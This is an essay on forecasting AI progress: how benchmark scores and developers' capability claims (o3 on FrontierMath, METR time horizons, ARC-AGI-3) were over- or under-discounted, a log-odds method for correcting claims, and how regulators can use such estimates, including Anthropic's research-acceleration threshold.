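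The leaderboard offers a partial check on whether the o3 announcement helped forecasters. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project answered before the announcement and finished 41st overall and 8th among early respondents, so the other 33 people in the top 41 must have answered later. Those 33 were 12% of the late respondents, while the top eight early respondents were 6% of the early group. Late respondents were therefore about twice as likely to finish near the top of the ranking, which covers all the questions and not just mathematics. With only 41 people, the difference could partly be luck, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that o3's scores made forecasts worse overall.

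### The best-of-five score and other bad starting points

On SWE-bench Verified, the median forecast of 88% overshot the outcome by seven points. Part of the reason may be that sources disagree about which score forecasters should have started from. Epoch AI lists 71.7% as the score to beat after o3, but Binksmith and colleagues excluded it because it was a best-of-five score. They accepted only single attempts, since programmers fixing a real bug do not have the hidden tests that pick out the best attempt.

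A forecaster who started from 71.7% was at least four and a half months ahead of the scores that would decide the forecasting question. By the organisers' count, the best single-attempt score rose from 55% to 62% in December 2024 and had reached only 70% by 8 May 2025.

Some respondents cited o3's score, arguing that benchmarks saturate quickly once scores reach the steep part of the curve. Others still reasoned from 55%, which should have pulled the median down. Epoch AI found the overshoot puzzling, since the models it had run had together solved 87% of the tasks at least once. OpenAI's later audit suggests another explanation, because the faulty tasks it found would limit a model without leaked answers to at most 83.6%, which is below the median forecast.

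On Cybench, the organisers told respondents that the best score was 35%, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, had measured OpenAI's o1 at 45%. The median forecast of 62% roughly tripled the odds of success implied by a 35% score. Raising the odds by the same factor from 45% would have given 71%, so the missing score may account for about nine of the 20 points by which forecasters fell short. Based on the few dozen written explanations, Epoch AI attributes the shortfall to two other causes. Many respondents stressed how hard the test was without extrapolating the trend in scores, and many expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores that would invite scrutiny.

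The $4.7 billion revenue figure was also out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The three companies' combined total at the end of the year was closer to $6.4 billion. If respondents had applied the same growth factor to that total, they would have forecast about $22 billion, still more than $8 billion too low. Revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year, while many respondents based their forecasts on revenue doubling or tripling.

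OSWorld had a different problem, which was that the test kept changing. An update in July 2025 altered most of its tasks, and about a tenth of them use live web pages. The starting and final scores therefore come from partly different tests, so nobody can say how much of the 13-point shortfall reflects better models.

None of these errors came from a company exaggerating. An overlooked evaluation and an old revenue figure distorted forecasts more than the dispute over o3's mathematics score did.

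### A year of bets on one number

Metaculus and Manifold ran their own versions of the FrontierMath question, which show how forecasts moved after the survey closed. In February 2025, Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) had a median of 65.7% from 15 forecasters. Even the lower quartile, 52%, was 11 points above the eventual outcome. In March the median was still 64.7%, according to a list of related questions beside Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022).

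Small groups of traders on Manifold made similar forecasts. In a version with cash prizes that closed on 12 February, 14 traders gave a 59% chance to a score of 50% or more and only 12% to the correct band, 40–45%.

By then OpenAI had reported 32% for o3-mini, so the best score in the headlines had gone from 2% to 25% to 32% in less than three months. The first figure came from Epoch AI's harness and the other two from OpenAI's. In Epoch's harness, the same three steps were 2%, about 10% and 11%. The forecasters had combined results from two sets of test conditions into one trend, which made progress look much faster than it was by the measure that would settle the question.

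| Date of forecast | Forecasters | Best score expected by the end of 2025 | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 20 December 2024 | Survey, early group | about 11% | −30 |
| 20 December to 20 January | Survey, late group | about 51% | +10 |
| February 2025 | Metaculus, 15 people | 65.7% | +25 |
| July 2025 | Manifold, separate market, 44 traders | 55.1% | +14 |
| Early December 2025 | Manifold, same market, 68 traders | 47.2% | +7 |
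| Later in 2025 | Metaculus, 22 people | 42.4% | +2 |

The separate market is Manifold's *Top FrontierMath score in 2025?*, whose figures are averages, not medians. Its description wrongly listed student competitions as the source of FrontierMath's problems, which may have made traders' forecasts less accurate.

Forecasts moved back towards the eventual outcome as results from Epoch AI accumulated, but some then fell too low. In late October 2025, traders on the play-money version of Manifold's market gave a 57% chance to a final score below 35% and a 73% chance to one below 40%. The best single run Epoch AI had seen by then scored 29%. Two months later, the final score was 40.7%.

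Those traders also disagreed about whether OpenAI's 32% counted. One, Bayesian, argued that the score was real and that the earlier market had already resolved above 30% because of it. Another, bens, compared it to taking a school exam with unlimited time and internet access, and saw no reason to take any company's internal score at face value. Bayesian replied that users will care about what the whole system can do. If the 32% counted, a score of 35% was only three points away, so the odds depended heavily on which trader was right.

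Forecasters did better on a narrower question. In March 2025, 14 forecasters, including students, answered Metaculus' *Will a large language model (LLM) solve ≥ 40% of FrontierMath questions* (2025). They gave an 18% chance that this would happen by mid-May, and it did not. Because the question had only two months to run, they had less room to extrapolate from a trend that did not exist.

### An easy gold medal

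A forecaster can also get a score right but misread what it means for other abilities. David Matolcsi, who works at the European AI Office, describes such a mistake in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*. He is a former silver medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which school pupils write proofs. When OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 25% on FrontierMath, Matolcsi was alarmed and asked Elliot Glazer of Epoch AI about it. Glazer was also shocked, and expected o3 to "crush the IMO" and win an easy gold.

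Matolcsi then tried o3-mini, which OpenAI said had scored 32% on FrontierMath. As far as Matolcsi knew, it could not solve any recent IMO problem. On a Hungarian school competition, it did about as well as the country's best eighth-grader. Despite repeated attempts, it never solved one problem that four ninth-graders and an eighth-grader had solved that December.

Matolcsi suspected the main reason was the format. FrontierMath grades only a final answer, while the IMO and most research mathematics require proofs. Problems with numerical answers tend to reward calculation over new ideas, and Matolcsi had found it surprisingly hard to write creative ones for student contests. If a model had scored 60% the next day, Matolcsi would not have known whether it had improved by one school year or reached a researcher's level.

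Glazer replied that the high scores had come from far longer reasoning, which the model used well, and Matolcsi accepted this as a reason to change his view. The model that scored 32% and the one Matolcsi tried ran under different conditions, which weakens the comparison between them. Matolcsi still did not know how capable to expect the high-scoring version to be, and Glazer promised to revise his olympiad predictions.

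The expectation came true within the year. The 2025 IMO took place in July, and the mathematician Daniel Litt says in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time* that basically every frontier model has won gold on it. Glazer had been about seven months early. Matolcsi was right that the public o3-mini was much worse at proofs than OpenAI's FrontierMath score suggested, but a reader who expected slow progress in proofs because of the essay would have made a worse forecast than Glazer did in his initial shock.

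Epoch AI's analysis of the survey contains a similar admission. Its writer predicted in May 2025 that the best FrontierMath score would clearly pass 50% by December, and thought 75% was reasonable. About a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so the writer reasoned that a model that mastered both would reach 75%. But those levels turned out to be a poor guide to which problems models could solve, partly because a model can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument. The writer also blames an overreaction to o3.

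### Chollet's two-to-one surprise

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 moved some forecasts in September 2026. Pixel Magazine reported that they had led François Chollet to bring forward his forecast for AGI, but his post, as quoted by another user in the replies to intenex's Hacker News comment, gives no date for AGI, old or new. In the post, he recalls being asked at the test's release when a leading model would saturate it. He had answered that it would take about a year, depending on how much developers targeted it. It took six months, which he called "about 2x faster than I anticipated". He added that the speed of progress would surprise many people.

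Even the two-to-one ratio depends on the harness. Astra saturated the test only with the Provider Adapter. In the standard harness, the best score was still 81.2% in November, eight months after the test came out. On that measure, Chollet's year had not yet passed, and his original answer could still prove about right. In a February post, which a third user quotes in the same discussion, Chollet mentioned how poorly models did "with a minimal harness" and predicted that scores would rise fast once the big laboratories aimed at the test. He may therefore have had the standard conditions in mind, though he did not say so.

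Two indexes gave forecasters conflicting evidence the same week. Pixel Magazine notes that Epoch AI's index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks, put Astra clearly ahead of every other model, while Artificial Analysis's index showed no gain over GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the two, only Epoch AI's index would have led someone to move a forecast forward.

### Patel and results that a computer can check

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced a larger change of mind on 13 November 2026. Patel had been known for doubting how useful AI models were. Epoch AI's survey analysis quotes Patel's earlier remark that models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers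 within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030 (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, November 2026).

A major reason was the speed of AI's progress in mathematics, which is much harder to dispute than a benchmark score. When a proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof, the result doesn't depend on a human baseline or on grading. Leaked answers cannot explain a proof of a theorem that no person had proved before.

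Some test conditions still matter for a forecast, because a proof shows that a system can solve a problem but not how often or how cheaply. When Pixel Magazine reported on it, Astra had settled two of the 68 open questions in FrontierMath Erdős, and no other model had settled any. Each attempt cost up to $300, and extra runs outside the official score cost more than $220,000. Patel's forecast also depends on progress in mathematics carrying over to AI research, where results are slower and harder to check. That kind of inference failed for o3-mini in early 2025, so the proofs establish Patel's starting point but not the forecast.

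### Too slow or too fast

The record partly supports the common view that forecasters underestimate AI. The survey's respondents were more bullish than most people, but their forecasts for Cybench, OSWorld and revenue were still too low. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons to high, which it did. The forecaster who wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities again* underestimated progress in 2026, as did Patel.

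Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had found the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling. They implied that METR's time horizons would reach eight hours by August. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) concluded that progress had been only somewhat faster than before. Time horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 210 days historically. At the end of the year, even Claude Opus 4.5 reached only about five hours.

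Counting these cases would give weak evidence, because people write essays about being surprised and rarely about being roughly right. The misses are also not independent, since one year of fast AI progress makes many forecasts too slow at once. The survey is better evidence because its organisers fixed the questions in advance, and its typical benchmark forecast was close. The median forecast was too low on four of the five benchmarks, but by about a point or less on FrontierMath and by 0.03 on RE-Bench.

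The timing of the errors is more useful to forecasters than their number. Most of the forecasts that were too fast came in the months after a striking and disputed score: the late survey group's, Metaculus's in February 2025, Glazer's olympiad prediction and the Epoch AI writer's 75%. Greenblatt's was also too fast, but it came from an argument about training methods. Most of the forecasts that were too slow either concerned measures that had not made headlines, such as revenue and computer use, or were made before the headline, as with the 11% for FrontierMath. Forecasters have the most reason to lower a prediction just after a record, and to raise one when nobody has announced anything about that measure for a while.

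## Turning a claim into a forecast: how large a discount

The pattern of past errors gives only the direction of a correction. Its size is the discount, the amount a forecaster takes off a claimed result. Five steps lead to it:

1. Name the quantity the forecast needs, including the conditions under which someone will measure it.
2. List every test condition that the announcement omits or that differs from the forecast's own.
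3. Find past re-tests of similar claims and note how far each one moved the number.
4. Shrink the claim by a typical movement, then average it with what the trend predicted before the announcement.
5. Widen the interval to cover what nobody outside the company knows.

### Naming the quantity

Forecasting the wrong quantity can cause a larger error than any disputed test setting. METR's time horizons, proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), are an example. METR estimates each model's horizon from a curve fitted to its successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. The tasks are self-contained, and software can grade the answers. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour task is best understood as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer, because the people who set the times did not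 know the projects.

Work inside a company is messier than benchmark tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own research. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from Epoch AI's combined index, which critics considered a poor basis, and some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. But even a ratio of 8 would be three times the ratio between o3's two FrontierMath scores. Forecasts of how much research AI will do inside companies should start from the internal figures.

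### A model of the reported score

For scores in percent, the arithmetic works best in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), because adding or subtracting on that scale can never push a score below 0% or above 100%. On that scale,

R = T + C + S + ε.

R is the reported score and T is the true score, meaning the score under the conditions the forecast assumes. C is the effect of testing under different conditions, S is the selection effect, and ε is noise that averages zero. C is negative if the developer tested the system under worse conditions than the forecast assumes.

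A forecaster who estimates the two biases as c and s can subtract them to get a corrected claim, R − c − s. The forecaster also has a prior, the score m that the earlier trend pointed to before the announcement. If P is the standard deviation of the prior and Q that of the corrected claim, the best estimate of T is

w × (R − c − s) + (1 − w) × m, where w = P² / (P² + Q²),

and its standard deviation is Q√w.

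If the claim and the prior are equally uncertain, each gets half the weight. Each undisclosed condition increases Q and moves the estimate towards the trend. A claim with all its conditions published gets most of the weight. The formula assumes the two errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped. A forecaster whose prior already reflects other people's excitement about the announcement counts the claim twice.

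The selection effect, s, is usually the smaller correction. It can be as large as 1.5 standard errors if the number of variants is unknown. Dividing the standard error of a proportion p by p(1 − p) converts it to log-odds.

### How far re-tests moved past claims

These are the disputed claims from the earlier cases that have a second measurement:

| Claim | Headline | Second figure | Change | Gap in log-odds |
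|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 on FrontierMath | 25% | 10% | −15 points | 1.1 |
| o3-mini on FrontierMath | 32% | 11% | −21 points | 1.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% | 62.7% | −37 points | 6.4 |
| AlphaZero's lead over Stockfish | 100 Elo | 52 Elo | −48 Elo | |
| GPT-4 on the bar exam | 90th percentile | 68th percentile | −22 places | |

The two FrontierMath gaps differ by six percentage points but are close in log-odds. They come from the same developer and the same test within six weeks of each other, so they provide little more evidence than a single observation would.

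Astra's gap of 6.4 is mostly an artefact of the scale, which stretches without limit near 100%. The gap would be 4.8 if Astra had scored 99.5% and 7.1 if it had scored 99.95%, a difference that a few moves in one game could make. At maximum effort in both harnesses, Astra scored 98.6% and 62.7%, a gap of 3.7. The scale is reliable between about 5% and 95%. Outside that range, it is better to use the score measured under the forecast's conditions than to calculate a correction.

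Elo differences and percentiles need separate treatment. An Elo difference is a kind of log-odds, and the 48 points AlphaZero lost equal 0.28 on the scale in the table. But an Elo difference describes results against one opponent, with draws counted as half a win, so averaging it with success rates would be meaningless. GPT-4's exam score of 298 needs no discount, because the correction applies only to the comparison group used to calculate its percentile.

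Even between 5% and 95%, equal increases in log-odds need not be equal increases in ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the problem to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase as going from 85 to 100. It adds that people choose benchmarks partly with current models in mind, so two measures that speed up together may share a flaw rather than confirm each other.

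The table also overstates the discount an average claim deserves, because people dispute and re-test the claims that look suspicious. When re-tests repeated the original conditions, scores hardly changed. GPT-4 scored 75.6% on the multiple-choice questions in Martínez's re-test, against 75.7% originally, and Microsoft's diagnostic system went from 85.5% to 83%, a gap of 0.2 in log-odds.

METR offers a better sample, because it re-measured models whose results were not in dispute. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded METR's task set from 170 to 228 and moved to new testing software. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes and o3's from 94 to 121, while that of one GPT-4 version fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR re-estimated 14 models, and its announcement lists old and new figures side by side for seven, of which five rose and two fell. On a logarithmic scale, the average change for those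 seven was a fall of about 4%, with a typical spread of a factor of 1.6 in either direction. Re-testing an ordinary claim therefore adds a good deal of uncertainty and almost no bias, at least when an independent tester also made the first measurement.

Developers' own claims probably fall in between. Changing only the harness moved Claude Opus 4.5 by 0.4 on SWE-bench Pro, and disguising the tasks of SWE-bench Verified lowered four models' results by 0.3 to 0.6. If one claim in five is as inflated as o3's and the rest are inflated by 0.1, the average is about 0.3. Those proportions are a guess, but a reasonable default discount is 0.3 to 0.5 for a developer's claim that omits one important condition, and about 1.1 for a claim like o3's, with an unreleased model, an undisclosed harness and an unstated amount of compute.

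### From a gap to months

Forecasters often need the discount as a delay. If a quantity doubles every d months, a claim that is too high by a factor r is early by

d × log₂(r) months.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, a horizon overstated 2.5 times is 4.8 months early. METR has published several other doubling times, and each gives a different delay for the same error:

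| Period and task set | Doubling time | Delay for a 2.5-fold overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025, original tasks | about 7 months | 9.3 months |
| Since 2023, original tasks | 165 days | 7.2 months |
| Since 2023, enlarged tasks | 131 days | 5.7 months |
| Since 2024, enlarged tasks | 89 days | 3.8 months |
| Reported in November 2026 | 3.6 months | 4.8 months |

The faster progress is, the fewer months a given exaggeration represents. The second and third rows cover the same period and mostly the same models, so the month-and-a-half difference between them comes largely from METR's choice of tasks. Converting an exaggeration to months therefore also depends on test conditions.

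The formula also assumes that every doubling is equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without that assumption and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An overstatement within the 2-to-30-minute range corresponds to less calendar time than the formula gives.

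o3's disputed claim allows a comparison with what happened, since Epoch AI first matched it with a public model a little under eight months after the announcement. The 2.5-fold gap converts to 9.3 months at a seven-month doubling and 4.8 at the November 2026 pace. By Greenblatt's estimates, horizons doubled about every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025, which would make the delay 8.0 or 5.9 months. The actual delay is within that range, but this is only a rough check, because nothing requires a maths score that cannot exceed 100% to double at the same rate as the length of software tasks.

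To convert a gap between percentage scores into months, it is better to divide the gap in log-odds by the monthly rise in log-odds on the same test. Survey respondents who answered before o3 expected FrontierMath scores to rise from 2% to about 11% in 13 months, or 0.14 in log-odds a month. At that rate, o3's gap of 1.1 equals about 8 months of progress and o3-mini's gap of 1.3 about 10. Epoch AI's best single run passed o3-mini's 32% between late October and the end of December 2025, 9 to 11 months after OpenAI's claim.

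A ratio as large as Naam's implies a much longer delay than these. A factor of 33 is five doublings, which take 18 months at the current pace and almost three years at the old one.

### How wide the interval should be

A time horizon has a wide margin of error even when nobody disputes it. In early 2026 METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, that range covers 13 months of progress, far more than the 4.8-month discount. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR first gave a figure of about 14.5 hours and lowered it after finding a mistake in its calculation, and that reviewers judged at least 16% of the successful runs on tasks over eight hours to be illegitimate. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the set of tasks it used.

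Published intervals also leave out some sources of error. METR treats the time people need for each task as exactly known, although it is an average of a few successful attempts or sometimes only an estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, included that uncertainty and found intervals 14% wider. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to 4.3 months of progress at the current pace. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, so a forecaster can trust the slope of this series more than its level.

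Forecasters also tend to make their own ranges too narrow. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, forecast a median time horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. If the distribution is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, it gives less than a 1% chance of 100 hours or more. Seven weeks later, after the Opus 4.6 result, Cotra guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours.

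In November Kinniment and colleagues found horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new and harder tasks. That is close to Cotra's original median, but because the tasks have changed, it does not show which guess was better. Cotra's range was too narrow in either case, since one new result led Cotra to abandon it.

### A worked example

On 31 January 2025, OpenAI reported that o3-mini had solved 32% of FrontierMath. Suppose that in early February a forecaster wants to predict the best score Epoch AI will measure by the end of 2025, which AI Digest's survey had asked about.

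OpenAI had said the model had one attempt per problem and could use Python. It had not said how long the model reasoned, which harness it ran in, or whether the problems were the ones Epoch would use. The closest precedent was o3, six weeks earlier, for which OpenAI's two scores on the same test differed by 1.1 in log-odds. The forecaster takes c = 1.1, with a standard deviation of 0.6 because one precedent is little evidence. On a test of about 180 problems, the standard error of a 32% score is 0.16 in log-odds, and s = 0.15 allows for a modest selection effect.

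The claimed 32% is −0.75 in log-odds. Subtracting 1.1 and 0.15 gives −2.00, or 12%, with a standard deviation of 0.62 after adding the noise. For the prior, the best earlier models had scored about 2%. Tripling their odds, a generous gain for one generation of models, gives 6%, or −2.75, and the forecaster sets its standard deviation at 0.8. Then

w = 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.62²) = 0.62,

and the estimate is 0.62 × (−2.00) + 0.38 × (−2.75) = −2.28, or 9%, with a standard deviation of 0.49. The 80% range runs from 5% to 16%. Epoch AI went on to measure 11%.

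The forecaster then adds 11 months of progress at 0.14 a month, or 1.52, which gives −0.76, a median of 32% for the end of the year. The rate of progress is also uncertain, and including a standard deviation of 0.8 for it brings the total standard deviation to 0.94.

One more adjustment is needed, because this calculation gives odds of roughly a thousand to one against Epoch's test confirming OpenAI's 32%. Nobody who knew so little about OpenAI's conditions should have been that sure. A simple repair is to give a one-in-ten chance that the conditions made no difference, so that c = 0, and to mix the two distributions:

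| Chance that the score is lower | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score at the end of 2025 | 13% | 21% | 34% | 51% | 67% |

The outcome was 40.7%, near the 60th percentile of this distribution. The distribution gives a 27% chance to a score of 50% or more, while traders in Manifold's cash-prize market that February gave 59%. A forecaster who had started from 32% without a discount and added the same progress would have predicted 68%, close to the 65.7% median on Metaculus that month.

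The example benefits from hindsight, since other reasonable choices for the prior, the spread and the rate of progress would have given different answers. Halving the discount suggested by the most similar dispute, from c = 1.1 to c = 0.55, would also have worked better. The median before the final adjustment would then have been 40%, almost exactly right.

### The case against routine discounting

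A forecaster who discounted every starting score would have done badly in 2025. Across the four percentage-scored benchmarks in the survey, the median forecasts missed by an average of 0.54 in log-odds. Taking 1.1 off every starting score, with the expected growth unchanged, would have lowered every forecast by the same amount and raised the average miss to 1.37. The clearest example is Cybench, where Epoch AI found that the median forecast of 62% was already 20 points too low. The discount would have lowered it to 35%, the score forecasters started from.

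The second measurement can also be the wrong basis for a forecast. Epoch AI measured o3 at 10% in April 2025, but the same model scored 33% on the repaired test with a larger token limit. A forecast discounted to 10% would have matched Epoch's measurement that spring but understated what o3 could do.

A discount is appropriate when the test conditions change between the claim and the forecast. Otherwise, it can count the same bias twice. If every point on a trend line is a company's own claim, and the next company claim will settle the question, generous conditions affect both the trend and the outcome, so c should be zero. It should also be zero for a forecaster who starts from a market price, because traders who distrust the headline have already lowered that price.

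The discount matters most for questions that close soon and may matter little for long-range forecasts. At the current pace, a 2.5-fold exaggeration shifts a milestone by less than five months, while forecasters who agree on every score still disagree by years about what the scores imply.

No discount is needed when the claim is only that something happened and anyone can check it, as with a proof that Lean accepts. A reader still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem mathematicians had in mind. The usual corrections do apply, however, to any estimate of how often the system will produce such a proof.

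## Using capability claims in policy

A forecaster who discounts a claim wants the most accurate estimate, so a forecast ten points too high is as bad as one ten points too low. A policymaker has to decide whether to act on the estimate, and the two possible mistakes are rarely equally harmful. Making a company delay a harmless model wastes money and time, but letting it release a model that helps criminals shut down hospitals could do far more harm. The policymaker should start from the same discounted probability as the forecaster, but may have good reason to act even when it is low.

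### When a discount changes the decision

Suppose a regulator must decide whether to require extra safeguards on a model that may be able to carry out serious cyberattacks. Let p be the probability that it can, C the cost of acting needlessly, and L the loss from failing to act when needed. Acting has an expected loss of (1 − p) × C, because it is a mistake only if the model is harmless. Doing nothing has an expected loss of p × L. Acting is therefore better when

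p > C / (C + L).

Doctors use the same rule. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* describes a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. His choice implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, since 1 / (1 + 4) = 20%. Regulators who cannot estimate the cost of a cyberattack can work backwards in the same way from the probability at which they would act.

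Suppose the developer's headline claim implies a 60% chance that the model is dangerous, and a discount for undisclosed test conditions lowers this to 35%. The table gives the expected losses in multiples of C.

| | L is ten times C | L equals C |
|---|---|---|
| Act if the probability is above | 9% | 50% |
| Expected losses at 60% | 0.4 if acting, 6.0 if not | 0.4 if acting, 0.6 if not |
| Expected losses at 35% | 0.65 if acting, 3.5 if not | 0.65 if acting, 0.35 if not |
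| Effect of the discount | None: act either way | Reverses the decision |

For these two probabilities, the discount reverses the decision only if L is between about 0.7 and 1.9 times C. Disputes over small probabilities matter more to a regulator for whom L is ten times C. The cutoff is then 9%, so a discount from 12% to 6% would reverse the decision.

Estimates of C and L are often rougher than estimates of p, but only the ratio of C to L matters. A regulator may know that a missed danger is much worse than a needless delay without being able to estimate the size of either.

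The discount should not depend on the stakes, because L already accounts for them. The Weather Channel has admitted exaggerating small chances of rain, for instance by reporting 5% as 20%. Someone who carries an umbrella whenever the chance is above 10% would then carry one too often. An adviser who inflates a risk to be on the safe side likewise leads the regulator to act too often, and the regulator cannot correct for this without knowing how much the adviser added.

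### Claims that are too low

Companies want high scores when they are selling a model. But evidence of dangerous abilities can oblige them to add safeguards, so they may also have a reason to report low figures for those abilities. Anthropic's estimate of how much AI speeds up its own research is a recent example of a claim that was probably too low.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this speed-up. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* put the speed-up at "not yet" a factor of two. SiliconANGLE noted that Anthropic was less confident of this than before.

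METR, which measures time horizons, read a private version of the report. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares it with the public one. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

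In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

METR published a larger study the same day. Over eleven weeks, its staff held about fifteen interviews at Anthropic and analysed internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a speedup as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

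Part of the evidence was a trend line through Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Its slope depends on which models and assumptions go into it:

| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's models, earlier estimate | about 1.7 |
| Anthropic's models, with newer unreleased ones | 1.9 (95% range 1.5 to 2.8) |
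| Other assumptions METR tried | 1.1 to 2.9 |

The 1.4 figure comes from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), which gives METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Unreleased models are a test condition that outsiders cannot see. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. In August 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* that Anthropic had an internal model that appeared stronger than Mythos and did not intend to release it.

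A policymaker needs the probability that the speed-up exceeds two, and "not yet" does not provide it. If the errors are bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, METR's estimate of 1.9 (range 1.5 to 2.8) implies a probability of roughly 40%. That probability is high enough to justify acting if L is ten times C, but not if L and C are equal. The 40% is rough because the range covers only the uncertainty in the models' scores, and because METR's baseline period differs from the one in Anthropic's policy.

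A threshold also has to specify the right quantity. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Cotra argues that this estimate is compatible with less than a doubling of overall progress. Algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace, because they are only one source of progress. If researchers' labour and experimental computing power matter about equally, labour must then speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times, and by more as good ideas get harder to find. A rule that referred only to "a doubling of research speed" could therefore be satisfied long before overall progress doubled.

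### What the redactions do to the estimate

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa quotes METR's warning that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

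Hidden evidence makes an outsider's estimate less certain, which can be a reason to act. Suppose the best estimate of the speed-up is 1.4 and the typical error is a factor of 1.17. The chance that the true figure exceeds two is then about 1%. If redactions raise the typical error to a factor of 1.38, the chance rises to about 13%, above the 9% cutoff. A regulator can then reasonably require a company to either show the evidence or accept the safeguards. Mowshowitz wants Congress to go further and subpoena the material, an idea he credits to the journalist Kelsey Piper.

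A conclusion can be correct even when the evidence offered for it is poor. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report, which rated the risk from automated research as very low. METR criticised the small staff survey behind that rating and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed with the rating because of other evidence, including its own tests. Without that evidence, it would probably have disagreed.

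### Disputed claims in official documents

In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 6 November, Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed. The amendment came about three months after the "not yet". Investors can sue over false statements in an S-1, so a company has more reason to be careful there than in a launch post.

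In his *2023 Year-End Report on the Federal Judiciary*, US Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that AI could apparently pass the bar exam, but he did not repeat the claim that GPT-4 had scored in the top 10%. Martínez's reanalysis later lowered the percentile but did not overturn the pass, so Roberts's statement needed no correction.

Experts wrote the *International AI Safety Report* for some 30 governments and published it in January 2025. OpenAI announced o3 after the writing had finished, so the chair, Yoshua Bengio, added a note about its results. He called o3's score on ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract reasoning, a breakthrough that many experts had thought out of reach. He also described the results as early ones that OpenAI had shared, and linked them to extra computing power, the main test condition. The model that OpenAI released in April scored more than 20 points lower on the test.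 An official who remembered only the breakthrough from Bengio's note would have overestimated the released model.

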